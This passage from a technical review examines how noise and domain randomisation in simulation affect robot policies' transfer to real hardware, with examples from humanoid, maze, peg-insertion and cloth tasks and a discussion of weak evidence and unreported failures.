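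The teams also do not test these noise settings one at a time. Liu and colleagues came closest when they compared two ways of giving the humanoid its target points. In one, the simulator calculated the targets from the robot's actual position, with an error of up to 5 centimetres along each axis. In the other, it calculated them from where the robot should have been. The noisy version completed more motions but drifted further from the intended path. Liu and colleagues suggest that the noise improved balance, but the two versions also calculated the targets from different positions. Training a third version with the actual position and no noise would show which change mattered.

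This position error is the same for all target points at a given moment, so it shifts the whole pose without changing its shape. A separate error on each target point distorts the pose. Together, these errors simulate mistakes in the robot's estimate of its own location and slight inconsistencies in the planner's targets. Meeden similarly split sensor noise into shared and independent parts.

The maze robot's training included errors of up to 20 centimetres in its estimated position, the width of one cell in its memory. Magnus and colleagues do not specify whether the error changes at every step. A fixed error would shift the whole map slightly, while one that kept changing would blur the map by placing the same wall in several neighbouring cells.

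The real maze test left out an important part of the sensor noise. In training, Magnus and colleagues distorted the terrain readings with noise, tilts and delays. On the real robot, they computed these readings from wall positions they had measured beforehand and a pose estimate from an overhead camera. The test therefore shows that the policy can explore a real maze when it has good terrain data, but not that the simulated sensor errors prepared it to use a real terrain sensor.

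CrossBFM's real-world scores suggest that its policies transferred reasonably well, but they do not cleanly measure the performance gap. On one of the humanoids, the average joint error when following a motion was 0.221 radians in reality and 0.202 in simulation, an increase of 9 per cent. In tasks defined by a reward, the robot scored higher in reality (0.562) than in simulation (0.508). But the real score covers only three tasks, while 0.508 is also the average that Do and colleagues report for this robot across 41 simulated reward tasks. The three real tasks may have been easier.

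### Calibration bias and measurement noise in precision insertion

InsertAnything has the most carefully structured noise of the four. Before an insertion, a person guides the real arm to the hole to record its position, and any error in that recording stays the same for the whole attempt. Ma and colleagues therefore give the simulated hole position an error with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre along each axis and keep it fixed for the episode. They also add separate position noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5 millimetres, that changes at every decision.

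Suppose they had instead put all of this error into white noise, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.5^2} = 1.12$ millimetres. The policy has a memory, so it could average its readings. In a 20-second attempt with 15 readings a second, averaging would reduce the error to

$$\frac{1.12}{\sqrt{300}} \approx 0.065 \text{ mm}$$

The policy could then learn to wait, average its readings and push straight down. On the real arm, the average would still be about a millimetre off, 50 times the tightest clearance, and the peg would press against the rim of the hole. A bias held constant throughout each episode instead gives the policy a reason to search for the hole by touch.

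The force readings need a different noise model. The team subtracts the sensor's zero error before every insertion, so a constant offset matters less. The simulated force may still have the wrong strength, because real fingertips and sensors respond differently from simulated ones. In each episode, the simulator therefore multiplies the force's strength by a random factor between 0 and 2 without changing its direction. In 30 per cent of episodes, it removes the force signal altogether.

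In simulation, one policy for round pegs succeeded in 97.1 per cent of attempts with force readings and 95.8 per cent when the team set those readings to zero. Training episodes without force readings may have taught the policy to work from position alone. On an unfamiliar L-shaped hole, however, removing the force readings reduced its success rate from 75.3 to 40.6 per cent.

The force noise is less realistic in one detail, because the simulator adds it after the filter that smooths the force signal, whereas real sensor noise passes through that filter. The added noise is white, with a standard deviation of 0.1 newtons. Filtering would reduce the variance of white noise to a seventh and give successive errors a correlation of 0.75. The raw noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.26 newtons to leave 0.1 newtons after filtering.

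Fluctuating force readings also made learning harder. In the policy's first design, the readings affected both which action it preferred and how randomly it explored. Without filtering, this design reached a success rate of only 35 per cent on the tightest square hole at the end of training. Filtering the force raised the rate to 56 per cent, making the amount of exploration independent of the readings raised it to 78 per cent, and doing both raised it to 84 per cent. As in Bordne and Biedenkapp's experiments, a change to the learning method recovered much of the performance without making the task easier.

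On the real arm, policies with force feedback completed 75 of 80 insertions at the tightest clearance, compared with 45 of 80 for policies without it. The team then shifted the recorded position of a hexagonal hole by up to 3 millimetres. The policy with force feedback succeeded in 38 of 45 attempts, and the policy without it succeeded in 31. For shifts of 2 to 3 millimetres, they succeeded in 11 and 7 of 15 attempts, respectively. Shifts that large occur in about one in eight training episodes.

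These tests compare policies with different sensors, and they show that touch helps when the recorded hole position is wrong. They do not compare different training noise, so they do not show whether a policy with the same sensors but only white noise in training would have failed, though the calculation above gives good reason to expect that it would.

### Remedies and evidence in surveys

The survey by Aljalbout and colleagues, which first appeared in October 2025, divides the sources of the reality gap into dynamics, perception, actuation and system design. It names four main remedies:

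- domain randomisation
- real-to-sim transfer, which uses real data to improve the simulator
- state and action abstractions, which give the policy inputs and commands that differ less between simulation and reality
- co-training on simulated and real data

Only domain randomisation depends mainly on random variation. The others reduce the mismatch or add real experience, and engineers can combine them with noise.

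The survey also describes errors that ordinary noise imitates poorly. Simulators compute motion in small time steps, and the resulting errors can accumulate over a long task. Smaller steps or a better numerical method address these errors more directly than added noise, but require more computing time. Turbulent air is so sensitive to its starting conditions that no simulator can reproduce a particular gust. Simulated people usually follow simple scripts, and a policy may learn to exploit their predictable reactions. Adding random variation to the scripts does not make those reactions realistic.

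Transfer is similarly limited for cloth. In a 2018 project described by He and Xu, a policy trained with randomised images and dynamics succeeded on the real arm in about 90 per cent of attempts at the easiest cloth task, but only 40 per cent when folding diagonally and 47 per cent when hanging the cloth up. In their reading, the policy's perception and rough movements transferred, but the behaviour of the material did not. They conclude that, for soft objects, heavier randomisation has done the least to narrow the gap between simulation and reality, and that changing what transfers has helped more, for example by transferring a single flinging movement instead of a complete policy.

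He and Xu also review ways to choose randomisation ranges without guessing. SimOpt adjusts the distribution of simulator parameters until simulated movements match recordings from the real robot. BayRn searches for the distribution whose policies earn the most reward on the real robot. In DrEureka, a language model proposes the randomisation, and the results matched those of human-designed pipelines. If a robot is too cautious, He and Xu recommend checking whether the ranges are too wide. If it fails abruptly, they recommend comparing real and simulated movements and looking for missing dynamics.

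He and Xu graded the evidence for one transfer claim from each of 185 papers. In 145 of them (78.4 per cent), the comparison isolated the component that was supposed to transfer, so no other change could explain the gain. Only 15 (8.1 per cent) did this and also reported how much the results varied. He and Xu found no independent replication that met their definition.

These figures cover robot transfer in general, including transfer between tasks, between robots, from human demonstrations, from models trained on internet data, and from simulation to reality. A paper can isolate the benefit of a pretrained network without testing any noise setting, so 78.4 per cent is not the share of papers with good evidence about noise. He and Xu selected the papers rather than sampling them at random, and they caution that the percentages do not describe the whole field.

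### What a successful robot can prove

A working robot shows that its training recipe was sufficient for that machine, task and test. For example, a humanoid using HoloMotion-2 completed a task of fetching water from a refrigerator in 16 of 20 attempts. The pushes, delays and sensor noise used in training did not prevent this, but the result does not show whether they were essential, helpful or irrelevant.

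Success with one recipe also doesn't show that others would fail. PACE produced working policies on many robots too, without randomising the dynamics. To find out which kinds of noise a policy needs, engineers would have to remove them one at a time, as OpenAI partly did with its robot hand.

Collecting more success reports does not solve this problem if the teams copy one another. Suppose nine out of ten teams use the same push settings from shared code, and the pushes make no difference. About nine out of ten working robots will then have trained with those pushes, which readers could easily mistake for proof that the pushes help. Readers could catch the mistake if they saw the same proportion among failed robots, but teams have little reason to publish failures.

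Reports of successful projects also omit failures. An engineer may try several ranges, watch the robot fail with most of them, and report only the last. Xu and Tran, by contrast, describe their broken cart and failed policies, which show more about the limits of randomisation than their one successful policy would have alone. He and Xu want researchers to record failed transfers alongside successes, so that others can learn when additional training data does harm. For noise, such a record would need to include the ranges that failed, the number of policies trained with each, and what the robot did.
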